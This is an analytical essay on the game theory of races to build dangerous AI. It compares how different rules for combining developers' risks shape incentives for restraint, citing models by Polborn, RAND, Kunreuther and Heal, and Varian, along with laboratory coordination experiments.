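Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. The race they discuss is to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that vastly outperforms people at nearly all mental work. In their argument, restraint means not developing ASI at all.

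Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions behind the case for the United States racing to build artificial superintelligence (ASI) also make racing very dangerous. These assumptions are that ASI would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and care above all about survival. A rival that expected to lose might attack data centres before the project was finished. If the developers lost control of a system that could defeat any army, their own state would be in mortal danger. If they kept control, the few people in charge would have enough power to overthrow a democracy from within. Each state would therefore prefer that nobody built ASI, and would race only if it thought its rival was racing.

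The argument's weak point is the inference that a state that dislikes a race would be unwilling to start one. Both sides prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing in a prisoner's dilemma too. The game is a stag hunt only if a state that trusted its rival to hold back would still decline to race alone, so *c*₁ has to be greater than *R*. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a "non-negligible" probability of war, lost control or political upheaval is enough. With the RAND payoffs, it is not. Suppose, as they do for a state intent on survival, that being at a rival's mercy is as bad as a catastrophe. Then *A* − *B* equals the loss from a catastrophe, and under the weakest-link rule *c* exceeds *R* only if accelerating carries a risk above 0.5 − *x*, which is 25% in the running example.

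Their argument looks better once we account for a difference in what restraint means. In the RAND model, somebody wins even if both countries hold back, but if both states refrain from building ASI, nobody wins and neither is at the other's mercy. A state that wants only security then gains little by racing alone but loses a lot if it is left behind. If racing is worth 1 against a restrained rival and 5 against a racing one, and each racer adds 3 to the danger, the state won't start a race (1 is less than 3) but will join one (5 is more than 3). This makes the game a stag hunt under the summation rule, which can't happen with the RAND payoffs.

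So a trust dilemma can arise without the weakest-link rule. It requires that the benefit of joining a race outweigh the danger joining adds. This is always true under the weakest-link rule, and it is true under the summation rule if being left behind is bad enough. Under the best-shot rule, a trust dilemma cannot arise if a lone racer has anything to gain.

The argument also holds only if states seek security rather than supremacy, and Katzke and Futerman's own evidence counts against this. To show why China might feel threatened, they cite Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who called on democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". A state with that aim has plenty to gain by racing while its rival holds back.

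Some of the dangers they describe don't fit the weakest-link rule well. They argue that competition pushes states to move resources from control research to making systems more capable. A second racer would then add its own danger and also make the first one's project more dangerous, so *c*₂ could be more than twice *c*₁. If the effect is strong enough, a state should hold back even if its rival races, so it doesn't need to trust its rival. A second racer may instead lower the risk of war, since they concede that China might not attack an American project if it thought it could win the race itself.

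It is unclear how much trust they require. They say verification could be far from perfect, because the trust needed falls as mutual racing gets worse relative to mutual restraint, which agrees with *R*/*c*. Their payoff table gives 10 to each state if both cooperate and 1 to each if both defect. As printed, it also gives 2 to a state that cooperates alone and 0 to one that defects alone. But then cooperating is best whatever the rival does, which makes this a harmony game and contradicts the text. The 2 and the 0 were probably swapped. In the stag hunt printed in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, the lone defector gets 2 and the lone cooperator 0. With that correction, cooperating is the better choice if the rival's chance of cooperating is above one in nine.

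An example elsewhere in the same paper implies a far higher figure. The United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of ASI if it builds it. If it doesn't, it believes there is a 20% chance that China will build ASI, which it considers just as bad as losing control. This is close to the first-system rule, since the United States faces only its own risk if it builds and only China's if it doesn't. It builds, because 10% is less than 20%. It would hold back only if the chance of a Chinese ASI fell below 10%, which means being more than 90% sure of China's restraint. Including war and the threat to democracy, which the example leaves out, would lower the figure. But the gap between 11% and 90% comes from how dangerous racing is assumed to be, and Katzke and Futerman decline to estimate the likelihood of losing control.

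### Unequal countries, different beliefs and later rounds

The RAND model treats the two countries as identical. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. In its model, the safety of the winner's system sets the risk, as under the first-system rule. Each state either races or pauses to make its system safe, and a state that pauses can still win. If a racing state wins, the risk of catastrophe is 15%. The paper measures the harm from a catastrophe relative to the benefit of a safe win.

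In their case of a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty, even a small advantage in capability makes a state much more likely to win. If the states are equal, the formulas make racing the only stable outcome when a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, the game is a stag hunt, and above 8.9 each state pauses whatever the other does. The first-system row above shows the same sequence.

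If one country has a lead, it might win 88% of the time when both make the same choice. With a lead that size, when a catastrophe is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, and the laggard races whatever the leader does. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion". The leader still wins 62% of the time, so it remains the likelier winner even though it pauses, while the laggard has little chance unless it races. Two identical countries could end up with one racing and one pausing only in a game of chicken, where either could be the one that races. Here, the country that is behind races.

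Abraham and colleagues also assume that both governments have the same information and see the risks the same way. Real governments could agree on every number and still disagree about the aggregation rule. Suppose that *c* is 3 and one government believes in the summation rule, so it holds back whatever its rival does. A rival that knows this will also hold back if it believes in the weakest-link rule, but will race if it believes in the best-shot rule. An unconditional promise of restraint can therefore lead one rival to hold back and another to race, even though both fear the same catastrophe.

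The assumption of a single choice may matter most. In a second version of the RAND model, the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. Abraham and colleagues consider a "grim trigger" strategy, in which both countries hold back until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. If *h* is the chance that AGI arrives in any given round, and careful and fast development are equally profitable in the meantime, their condition for lasting restraint simplifies to *hR* < *c*. With *R* at 2 and *c* at 1, which is a prisoner's dilemma when the countries choose only once, restraint can last as long as *h* is below one half. A country that cheats gets its positional gain only if AGI arrives before the rival responds, but the danger lasts for the rest of the race.

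That result depends on each country noticing within a round that the other has sped up. It also becomes harder to sustain if fast development earns more along the way, or as AGI gets closer and *h* rises (a change the RAND model does not include). In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND paper on the United States and China, Root (2026) finds that repeated play makes competition worse. In the paper's single-round game, the two countries end up sabotaging each other. Root reports that conditions for cooperation could emerge once the model includes existential and systemic risks that accumulate.

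Accumulating risk can also turn a harmless-looking choice into a dilemma. In the race game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two unsafe developers earn more in each round than two safe ones. Over the whole race, two safe developers can expect 59 each, while two unsafe ones can each expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Both would therefore have done better to be safe once the accumulated risk passes about 13%. This happens even without a shared catastrophe, since the risk in that game falls on the developer that takes it.

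Later rounds also let one country's choice influence the other's. *Against racing to AGI* presents the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma and then objects, among other things, that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If the rival copies whatever a country does, the only possible outcomes are mutual restraint, worth 0, and mutual racing, worth −*c*₂, so restraint is better under every aggregation rule. Such copying is easier to imagine between two governments that watch each other closely than among a dozen companies and states.

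## When the most reckless project sets the risk

In the RAND model, two countries each choose between two speeds. In reality, there are more than two projects, and some may be only slightly more careful than others. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, allows for both in a model where the world's risk depends only on the least restrained project.

Polborn's opening example is the atomic bomb. In 1942, physicists in the Manhattan Project worried that a nuclear explosion might start a chain reaction in the atmosphere and end life on earth. They disagreed about how likely this was. Hans Bethe was convinced that there was no danger, while Enrico Fermi joked on the way to the first test that he put the chance at about ten percent. The project went ahead after a calculation put the chance slightly below three in a million. Polborn calls this sort of precision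 "pure fantasy". In any single model of the explosion the atmosphere either ignites or doesn't, so the uncertainty is about whether the physicists have the right model. They sometimes had the wrong one, as when an early hydrogen bomb was two and a half times as powerful as its designers had calculated because they had treated one of the isotopes in its fuel as nearly inert.

### A threshold nobody can see

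In Polborn's model, *N* players each develop their own version of the same technology and choose how loosely to restrict it, measured by *x*. For a bomb, *x* might be the size of the explosion, and for an AI system it might be how much the system may do without human approval. Restraint here means tighter limits on what a project builds, rather than slowing down or stopping.

The technology causes a catastrophe at a critical level of *x* that is unknown but the same for everyone. *F*(*x*) is the probability that this level lies at or below *x*. The project with the loosest limits will reach it first, so the risk to the world is *F*(*x*ₘₐₓ), where *x*ₘₐₓ is the highest level that any project chooses. If the critical level is low enough for a careful project to reach, a project with looser limits will reach it too. The failures therefore overlap completely, as with Hirshleifer's dykes, and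 the weakest-link rule is exact.

If nobody reaches the threshold, the players compete for a prize, and player *i* wins with probability

*x*ᵢ^α / (*x*₁^α + … + *x*ₙ^α)

The exponent α measures how decisive a technological advantage is. If one of two players has limits 10% looser than the other's, it wins 57% of the time when α is 3 and 95% of the time when α is 30.

A catastrophe is worth −1 to every player, and surviving but losing the contest is worth 0. Winning is worth π, which can differ between players. A player with a π of 0.1 considers winning a tenth as good as a catastrophe is bad. Its expected payoff is

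(1 − *F*(*x*ₘₐₓ)) × (chance of winning) × π − *F*(*x*ₘₐₓ)

A player's own *x* always affects its chance of winning, but it affects the risk only if that player is the least restrained. Suppose α is 3 and your *x* is half that of your only rival. Your chance of winning is then one in nine. If you raise your *x* to match your rival's, your chance rises to one half and the risk stays the same. Any player that is more careful than the most reckless one can raise its chance of winning in this way without adding to the risk, so in equilibrium all players choose the same level.

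Players with very different values reach the same outcome. Polborn's formal result holds for any positive π, however small. A player that cares nothing about winning has no reason to loosen its limits, but its caution doesn't protect anyone.

Once everyone is at the same level, a player can gain only by going beyond it. Doing so adds danger that is equally bad for all players, but the gain is proportional to π, how much the player values victory. The player with the highest π is therefore the first to be tempted. If that player would rather stay at the current level, so would everyone else. The other players' values of π therefore don't affect which levels are stable, whether they are close to the highest or a hundredth of it.

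It is always an equilibrium for every player to remove all restrictions, whatever the players want and however dangerous the technology is. A player that restored some limits while the others had none would lose ground in the contest without reducing the risk.

Polborn suggests that criminal gangs face a similar problem. Each gang in a city gains an advantage over the others by being more violent, but if the violence passes some unknown level, the government cracks down on all of them.

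### How much danger the players accept

There can be many stable levels between total safety and total recklessness. The safest is the one at which the keenest player would stop loosening its limits. A 1% increase in *x* raises that player's chance of winning by about the same amount whether *x* is high or low, because the contest depends on the ratios between players' values of *x*. But when *x* is tiny, a 1% increase adds hardly any danger. So when everyone is very safe, the player benefits from being slightly less safe than the others, and it keeps loosening its limits until the extra danger of another step cancels out the competitive benefit.

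Polborn works out an example in which the risk rises in a straight line with *x*, starting from zero. The risk in the safest equilibrium is then

[1 + (*N*² / (*N* − 1)) × (1 + π/*N*) / (απ)]⁻¹

where π belongs to the keenest player. With two players, a π of 0.1 and an α of 3, the first fraction is 4 and the second is 1.05/0.3, or 3.5. Their product is 14, so the risk is 1/15, or about 6.7%.

At that level, each player's expected payoff is −0.02. This is less than the 0 it would get by losing for certain in a perfectly safe world, or the roughly 0.05 it would get if both players kept to very tight limits. The players accept the danger only because neither can reduce it alone.

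For ten players the formula gives 2.6%. If α is 30 instead, it gives about 42% for two players and 21% for ten. But the formula understates the risk in larger groups. Polborn derives it by checking that no player gains from loosening its limits slightly, but his equilibrium condition also requires that no player gains from loosening them a lot. Consider ten players who each accept a 21% risk when α is 30. If one of them loosens its limits by a tenth, the risk rises by about two points, but that player's chance of winning (if everyone survives) jumps from 10% to 66%. The player's gain from the better odds is about twice its loss from the added danger, so the 21% level isn't stable. The table compares Polborn's figures with the lowest risk at which no player gains from loosening its limits by any amount.

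| Players | α = 3, Polborn's formula | α = 3, large steps checked | α = 30, Polborn's formula | α = 30, large steps checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 42% | 42% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 6.1% | 39% | 40% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 3.4% | 21% | 34% |

More decisive contests are much more dangerous. This seems to hold beyond Polborn's model, since *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) also finds that races are usually riskier when a small lead greatly improves the odds of victory. If α is high enough in Polborn's model, every restrained equilibrium disappears and only maximal recklessness is left. This can happen even if all the players consider winning trivial compared with surviving.

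The formula doesn't include the steepness of the line that relates *x* to risk. Suppose researchers find a technique that halves the danger at every level of *x*. The players then loosen their limits twice as far, and the risk returns to 6.7%. All of the benefit goes into more powerful technology. Safety research lowers the risk in this example only if it goes so far that even an unrestricted system would carry less than a 6.7% risk. The exact cancellation depends on the relationship being a straight line, but anyone who hopes that better safety techniques will make a race safer has to explain why the racers wouldn't use the improvement to go faster.

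In the model, loosening limits costs nothing, but in reality building more capable AI is very expensive. Polborn also considers the case where raising *x* costs money. Players who care much less about winning may then settle at a lower level than the leaders, and a large enough cost stops players from escalating to maximal recklessness. He expects the other results to hold. The less keen players would be safer, but the keenest player would still set the world's risk, so this would not make the world safer.

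### Are two rivals more dangerous than ten?

The figures fall as the number of players grows, which Polborn finds surprising. With ordinary pollution, more polluters usually means more pollution, because each bears a smaller share of the harm. But if a catastrophe kills everyone, "dead is dead", as Polborn puts it, and the harm to each player is the same whether there are two players or ten.

Each developer gains less from recklessness as the number of rivals grows. When α is 3, loosening its limits by 1% raises a developer's chance of winning by about 0.75 percentage points against one rival, but by only 0.27 points against nine. More rivals also reduce each developer's chance of the prize, so each has slightly less to lose in a catastrophe and more reason to be reckless. Polborn shows that this second effect is too weak to matter if π is at most 1, which only requires that nobody would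 take an even gamble between winning and catastrophe. A single developer has nobody to beat and therefore no reason to take any risk, and the danger is greatest when there are two.

This compares the *safest* equilibria, and it assumes that the keenest of ten players is no keener than the keenest of two. That would be odd, because a larger draw from the same pool is more likely to include a very reckless project, and under the weakest-link rule the most reckless project sets the risk for everybody.

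If each player's π is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and some maximum, the highest of *n* independent draws is on average *n*/(*n* + 1) of that maximum. This is 67% for two players and 91% for ten, so the keenest of ten is typically about 36% keener than the keenest of two. When α is 3, the keenest of ten would have to be about 2.1 times as keen for ten players to be as dangerous as two, so ten are still safer. When α is 30, being about 40% keener is enough, so ten players are only slightly safer than two.

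Assuming that players' keenness to win is spread evenly may also be too optimistic. If most players care moderately about winning and a few care enormously, the keenness of the keenest player rises faster as more players join. With an exponential distribution, which has such a long tail, the keenest of ten is on average 1.95 times as keen as the keenest of two. That nearly cancels the benefit of having more players even when α is 3, and a longer tail would turn it into a harm. Polborn concludes that a diversity of developers is "not necessarily harmful", which is true in his model but is weak evidence about a world where newcomers may be more reckless than the incumbents.

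Projects can also be reckless by mistake. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg imagine several people who all want what is best for everyone and can each take some irreversible step alone. Each judges independently whether the step would do more good than harm. Even if their judgments are right on average, the person with the most optimistic estimate is the one who acts, and that estimate is probably too optimistic. The more people who could act, the more likely it is that someone will act when they shouldn't.

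Suppose the true risk of a training run is 15%, and independent estimates of it are spread evenly between 0 and 30%. The lower of two estimates averages 10%, while the lowest of ten averages 2.7%. In a group of ten, the most optimistic project will typically put the risk at less than a fifth of its true value. The problem is smaller if the projects all use the same evidence, because their errors will then be similar, though they may all be wrong together.

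The unilateralist's curse and Polborn's contest make each other worse. In the curse alone, the careful majority stays careful. Under the contest, once one project has gone ahead on a mistaken estimate, the others gain by loosening their own limits to match, even those that estimated the risk correctly. Bostrom and his co-authors propose that people facing the curse should defer to the group to some extent, for example by sharing their reasons before acting or by accepting a majority decision. This is reasonable to ask of scientists who want the same outcome, but much harder to ask of rivals, who would wonder whether a competitor's warning was sincere.

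### Which equilibrium do people reach?

When several outcomes are stable, the mathematics alone doesn't determine which one occurs. Hirshleifer thought that people facing a weakest-link problem would settle on the best equilibrium. Polborn mentions this view when he compares safest equilibria. The experimental evidence for Hirshleifer's view is mixed.

The best-known test is van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Groups of 14 to 16 people played a game for ten rounds. In each round everyone privately chose a whole number from 1 to 7, which we can think of as effort, and earned

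$0.60 + $0.20 × (lowest number in the group) − $0.10 × (own number)

Each person got $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. Someone who chose 7 while another person chose 1 got $0.10. Each of the seven numbers is an equilibrium when everyone picks it, and every player would prefer that everyone choose 7.

*When and Why?*, Devetag and Ortmann's critical survey of such experiments, reports that choices fell quickly to the worst equilibrium. Other researchers have since repeated the result with groups of 6 to 14. In some sessions, van Huyck and his co-authors removed the cost of choosing a high number for several rounds, and people quickly converged on the best outcome. When the cost came back, the groups collapsed again, even though everyone had just watched the others cooperate. A rival's record of restraint when it had little to lose may therefore be poor evidence of what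 it will do later.

Pairs did much better. Two people who played together repeatedly reached the best outcome, but people whose partner changed at random each round did not.

Large groups fail partly because each member needs more confidence in every other member. Suppose you expect each of the others to choose either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 pays better if the chance that *all* of them choose 7 is above 50%. With one partner, you need only 50% confidence in that partner. In a group of 15, you need about 95% confidence in each of the 14 others, assuming they decide independently. The RAND game required 67% confidence in a single rival when *c* was 3. By the same calculation, with nine rivals it would require about 96% confidence in each.

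This complicates the claim that two rivals are the worst case. In Polborn's model, the best equilibrium is safer with ten players than with two, but in laboratory experiments large groups tend to miss the best equilibrium while stable pairs find it. If two governments reached their safest equilibrium at α = 3, the risk would be 6.7%. If ten companies ended up at maximum recklessness, the risk would be that of an unrestricted system, which could be far higher.

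Devetag and Ortmann are more optimistic than the early results suggest. They conclude that coordination failure is "likely to be the exception rather than the rule", in the laboratory and outside it, because small changes to the game often prevent it. In the experiments they review, people coordinated better when

- the best outcome paid much more than the others,
- effort cost less,
- the game lasted for more rounds, so that trying a higher number once was a smaller sacrifice,
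- people could choose among 101 levels instead of seven and creep upwards in small steps.

Communication also helped. In one set of two-player stag hunts, players regularly failed to coordinate when neither could send a message, still failed fairly often when only one could, and stopped failing when both could.

The order of moves seems to matter too. Harrison and Hirshleifer's strong results came from games in which people moved one after another. When people chose at the same time, they made only partial progress towards the theoretical ideal. Similarly, Polborn points out that in his model only the safest equilibrium remains if players move in sequence and can see earlier choices. A project that goes first can then tighten its limits, knowing that the others will have no reason to undercut it by much. But choices in the laboratory are final, whereas an AI company that announces strict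 limits can loosen them next year, and its rivals know this.

It is unclear how far these results apply to states. The subjects played for small sums, knew the exact payoffs and could try again in the next round. Governments can talk, inspect and negotiate, which should help, and the United States and China resemble a stable pair more than a group of strangers. But governments don't know where the danger begins and may not get a second attempt.

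The effort game also leaves out rivalry. No player gains from another's loss, so the only problem is trust. Players in Polborn's contest are also tempted to pull ahead. Large groups failed in the effort game even without that temptation, which is worrying evidence about AI, and the successes in pairs are less reassuring than they look because those players didn't face it either.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* does include rivalry. Its 338 participants raced in pairs, and each round they chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices raised the risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. People behaved no more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%. They were more likely to choose unsafe development if their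 opponent had just done so or if they were behind.

That looks like the matching behavior in Polborn's model, but the reasons must be different. Copying the most reckless player in Polborn's contest adds no danger, whereas the setback in the experiment hit only the person who had taken the risk, so people who copied an unsafe opponent endangered themselves. If people copy a reckless rival even when doing so endangers them, they will presumably copy at least as readily when it adds no danger. The finding needs to be replicated, because it came from an exploratory analysis after the researchers' preregistered hypotheses failed.

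### Raising the floor

Under this rule, efforts to reduce the danger have to change what the least safe project does.

The obvious way to lower the risk is to set a minimum standard for everyone. Suppose the two players in the 6.7% example agree to a limit that keeps the risk at 1%. Each still has an even chance of winning, and its expected payoff rises from −0.02 to about 0.04. Even the keenest player is better off, since a common limit doesn't change anyone's relative position. But a player could gain more by secretly doubling its *x*, which would raise the risk to 2%, its own chance of winning to 89%, and its expected payoff to about 0.07. So the players should be willing to sign such an agreement but can't rely on each other to keep it without a way to check.

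The standard also has to bind the most reckless project. Under the weakest-link rule, strict regulation in one country achieves nothing if a project elsewhere has looser limits, and the regulated companies lose their competitive position. An agreement among the most safety-minded developers has the same weakness. The most eager player determines which levels are stable, so it has to accept the agreement or others have to be able to impose it.

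Another approach is to make winning less valuable or a small lead less decisive. Polborn notes that the contest can also represent dividing up a technology's benefits, with a high α giving most of them to the strongest player. If an agreement spread the benefits more evenly, so that α fell from 3 to 1, the two-player risk would fall from 6.7% to 2.3%. Halving the keenest player's π instead would lower it to 3.5%. Neither change requires knowing where the danger threshold lies.

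In the model, learning where the critical level lies would help more than anything else, including techniques that push the danger further away. If everyone knew the level, they could all stop just short of it, and nobody would gain by going further, because the next step would mean certain catastrophe. Real dangers may not have such a sharp threshold, and a player who thinks the evidence is wrong could still cross it.

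In a weakest-link problem, only improvements to the least safe project lower the world's risk, so a careful company might do more good by giving its safety methods to a careless competitor than by using them itself. But the competitor may respond as the players did when the technology became safer, and use the methods to loosen its limits, so the help is more reliable if it comes with a condition.

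*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a bargain of this kind. Two states are racing to build transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to give its owner a lasting advantage. Some discoveries they make on the way turn out to harm both states. The leader shares part of its research, and in return the laggard stops pursuing the most dangerous technology.

A cash payment fails because neither side can trust the other to stick to the deal. If the leader pays in one lump, the laggard can take the money and carry on racing. If the leader pays in instalments, it will have no reason to continue once it is so far ahead that the laggard can't catch up. The laggard can foresee this, so it refuses at the start. Sharing knowledge avoids the problem because it keeps the laggard close enough behind to credibly threaten to race again if the leader stops sharing.

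When the prize for finishing first is large, a bargain can prevent a race only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too big nor too small. A leader that is far ahead doesn't need a deal, and a laggard that is almost level presumably has too good a chance of winning to give it up. Stafford and Trager also find that these bargains can survive when the two sides can't monitor each other perfectly, which matters for software that is easy to hide.

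Stafford and Trager take their title from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries that join the treaty without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. In the early 1960s President Kennedy expected the number of nuclear states to grow rapidly. According to Stafford and Trager, about 40 countries can now build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. They think civilian assistance helped persuade countries such as Egypt and Ukraine to go without nuclear weapons. They acknowledge that protection by nuclear-armed allies was also a reason for restraint, and that some critics believe the assistance helped spread weapons technology.

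That last worry is stronger for AI. A power station and a bomb are different objects, even if building them takes some of the same knowledge. It is less clear which AI discoveries a leader could share that would satisfy a rival without helping it build what it had promised not to build. Stafford and Trager leave open how to measure the amount of research shared. They suggest that a leader could hand over everything it had produced up to a certain date, or disclose particular milestones on a schedule.

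Their model doesn't use the weakest-link rule, because each new technology a state deploys brings its own chance of harm. Under Polborn's assumptions, the value of a pact depends on how many rivals remain outside it. If two players become one, the remaining developer has no rival and so no reason to take any risk. If three become two, the risk in the safest equilibrium rises slightly (from 6.1% to 6.7% when α is 3), unless the player that drops out was the keenest.

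## When every project adds to the risk

Under the summation rule, any project can lower the risk to the world by holding back, because this removes its contribution from the total whatever its rivals do. Under the weakest-link rule, only the least safe project can lower the risk this way.

A project may still choose not to stop. Suppose each of three projects would lose 100 in a catastrophe, and one of them adds a 5% risk. By stopping, that project would reduce its own expected loss by 5 and each rival's by 5. If it would lose 8 by stopping, it will carry on, even though stopping would reduce the three projects' combined expected loss by 15 and the rest of the world's by far more. Part of that 8 is probably lost position, which the rivals would gain. In that case, the three together would lose less than 8 if the project stopped, so the gap between its interest and the group's is even wider.

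### Why a reckless rival makes care less valuable

Adding the risks is only an approximation, because once one project has caused a catastrophe, another's caution can no longer prevent it. Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, work out how this changes each party's incentives. Their main example is an airline deciding whether to screen its baggage when it also receives unscreened bags from other airlines. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 was in a bag that started in Malta, and nobody inspected it at Frankfurt or Heathrow on the way.

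In the two-airline version, an airline that doesn't screen has a probability *p* of loading a bomb that explodes on its own plane, and a probability *q* of passing on a bomb that explodes on the other airline's plane. Screening costs *c* and removes both dangers. An airline loses *L* if a bomb explodes on its plane. The table gives the expected cost to the airline that chooses the row.

| | Other airline screens | Other airline does not |
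|---|---|---|
| **Screen** | *c* | *c* + *qL* |
| **Do not screen** | *pL* | *pL* + (1 − *p*)*qL* |

If the other airline screens its bags, an airline saves *pL* by screening its own. If the other airline does not, screening reduces the expected loss from *pL* + (1 − *p*)*qL* to *qL*, a saving of *p*(1 − *q*)*L*. This saving is smaller because a plane can be destroyed only once, and with probability *q* a transferred bomb would destroy it despite the airline's own screening.

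Kunreuther and Heal set *p* at 20%, *q* at 10% and *L* at 1,000. With these values, screening is worth 200 to an airline if the other screens and 180 if it doesn't. At a cost of 185, each airline wants to screen only if the other does, so the game is a stag hunt. Each pays 185 if both screen and faces an expected loss of 280 if neither does. If screening costs less than 180, each airline screens whatever the other does. If it costs between 200 and 280, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, where neither screens though both would be better off if both did.

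An AI catastrophe harms all rivals at once, so for two projects *p* becomes the project's own risk and *q* its rival's. Removing its own risk, whether by stopping or by becoming perfectly safe, is still worth *pL* to a project if its rival is safe and *p*(1 − *q*)*L* if its rival is not. Restraint therefore keeps 95% of its value against a rival with a 5% risk, but only 10% against a rival with a 90% risk.

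Independent risks behave like a sum when they are small and like a weakest link when they are large. Suppose a project's own risk is 10% and *L* is 1,000, so that restraint is worth 100 beside a safe rival. Beside the 5% rival it is worth 95, so the rival's choice affects the project's decision only if restraint means giving up between 95 and 100. This is close to the summation rule, under which the decision never depends on the rival. Beside the 90% rival, restraint is worth 10, so the rival's choice matters if restraint means giving up anything between 10 and 100. This is close to the weakest-link rule, under which a project gains nothing by being more careful than a reckless rival.

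Many moderately dangerous rivals have the same effect as one very dangerous rival. With nine rivals, restraint keeps 91% of its value if each has a 1% risk, but only 39% if each has a 10% risk. A catastrophe that harms everyone is like a virus in a computer network, where one infected machine can damage all the others. Kunreuther and Heal show that the incentive to protect a machine in such a network falls towards zero as the number of unprotected machines grows. Airline screening, by contrast, keeps at least about 37% of its full value even with a very large number of airlines, because a bomb destroys only one plane and each airline is less likely to receive any particular bomb.

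Some of the remedies that work for airlines would be hard to use for AI projects. Kunreuther and Heal calculate that if the law made each airline pay for damage its bags did to the other, an airline would screen whenever *c* was below (*p* + *q*)*L*, or 300 in their example. But nobody could collect damages after a catastrophe that destroyed companies and courts. A fine imposed in advance avoids this problem. If screening costs 185, a fine of slightly more than 5 would make it the best choice whatever the other airline did. But this requires an authority that can fine both parties, which rival states don't have. Airlines can also agree through their trade association to refuse bags from any airline that doesn't screen. Refusing to do business with a reckless AI project wouldn't protect its rivals from the consequences of its failure.

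Some precautions become more valuable when others are careless. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) gives the example of vaccination, which is worth less to a person if everyone else has already had the vaccine. Defences against a rival's AI, if any were possible, would work the same way. So a government that expects its rival to be reckless has less reason to make its own project safe and more reason to spend the money on protecting itself.

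### Tipping

When one party takes care, it raises the value of everyone else's care, so a few parties may be able to change what all the others do. Heal and Kunreuther call this tipping. They illustrate it with a computer-network example of three parties with unequal risks, which we can read as three AI projects. Two have a 10% risk each, the third has a 50% risk, and a catastrophe costs each project 1,000. Becoming safe would cost each of the first two 85.

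While nobody else is safe, the first project values its own safety at

0.10 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 1,000 = 45

which is less than 85, so it doesn't pay for it, and neither does the second. If the third project becomes safe for some outside reason, such as a new law, the 0.50 drops out and the value doubles to 90. Both of the others then find safety worth 85. The risk to the world falls from 59.5% to 19% when the third project changes, and then to zero when the other two follow.

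The change can also spread in steps. Suppose safety would cost the second project 95 instead of 85. When only the third project is safe, the second project's own safety is worth 90, so it doesn't follow. But the first project still does, and once both are safe, the second project's safety is worth the full 100, so it follows too. Heal and Kunreuther call this cascading.

Whether other projects follow depends on which one becomes safe first. If one of the 10% projects became safe on its own, the value of safety to the other would rise only from 45 to 50, and nothing more would happen. Heal and Kunreuther prove that if each party endangers all the others equally, the smallest group that can tip the rest consists of the parties that impose the most risk. Their later paper, *Modeling interdependent risks* (2007), adds that this group is also the cheapest to persuade. A company that hopes to lead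 by example usually considers itself safer than its rivals. In this model, that makes it a poor candidate for tipping them, though its own restraint still lowers the risk.

The model also leaves out competition. An airline in the model gains nothing from being the only one that doesn't screen, apart from saving the cost of screening. AI projects might gain more from racing as others drop out, because the only project still racing may have an especially good chance of winning. That would work against tipping. In the RAND model, however, the positional gain from racing is the same whether or not the rival races, so tipping could still happen there.

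### Who supplies the effort?

In Kunreuther and Heal's model, each party is either safe or not. Varian instead lets two parties choose how much effort to put into a system's safety and asks which of them supplies it. In the case he calls total effort, the chance that the system works depends on the sum of their efforts. Each party has a level of total effort beyond which a little more safety no longer justifies the extra effort, and it makes up any shortfall between the other party's effort and that level.

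For example, suppose a total effort of *X* leaves a risk of e^(−*X*), so that each extra unit cuts the remaining risk by the same proportion. A party that values survival at *v* and bears a cost of *c* per unit of effort will stop adding effort when the risk falls to *c*/*v*. To use invented values, suppose A and B each value survival at 100, and a unit of effort costs A 5 and B 15. A would stop at a 5% risk and B at 15%. A therefore makes all the effort and B makes none, because A's effort brings the risk below the level at which B would stop.

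If B helped, A would reduce its own effort by the same amount and the risk would stay at 5%. Together they would prefer a risk of 2.5%, because survival is worth 200 to them jointly. With twenty such parties, the best level would be 0.25%, but the risk would still be 5% if A had the lowest costs, because A counts only its own benefit.

Under the weakest-link rule, the same two parties would end up with a risk of 15% at best. A would have no reason to do more than B, so the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level. Varian finds that adding parties with varied costs tends to make a total-effort system more reliable and a weakest-link system less so. Under the best-shot rule, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost again does all the work, so a state with an enormous amount to lose may do it even though another state could do it for less.

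Under the weakest-link rule, a first mover can lead the others to the safest equilibrium, but under total effort it can announce that it will do nothing and leave the work to someone else. If A does this in the example, B brings the risk down to 15%, so A has an 85% chance of getting 100 without doing any work, which is worth 85. Doing the work itself would give A a 95% chance of getting 100, but the effort would use up about 15, leaving only 80. So A does nothing, and the risk triples from 5% to 15%. Varian shows that moving in sequence never makes a total-effort system safer than moving at the same time.

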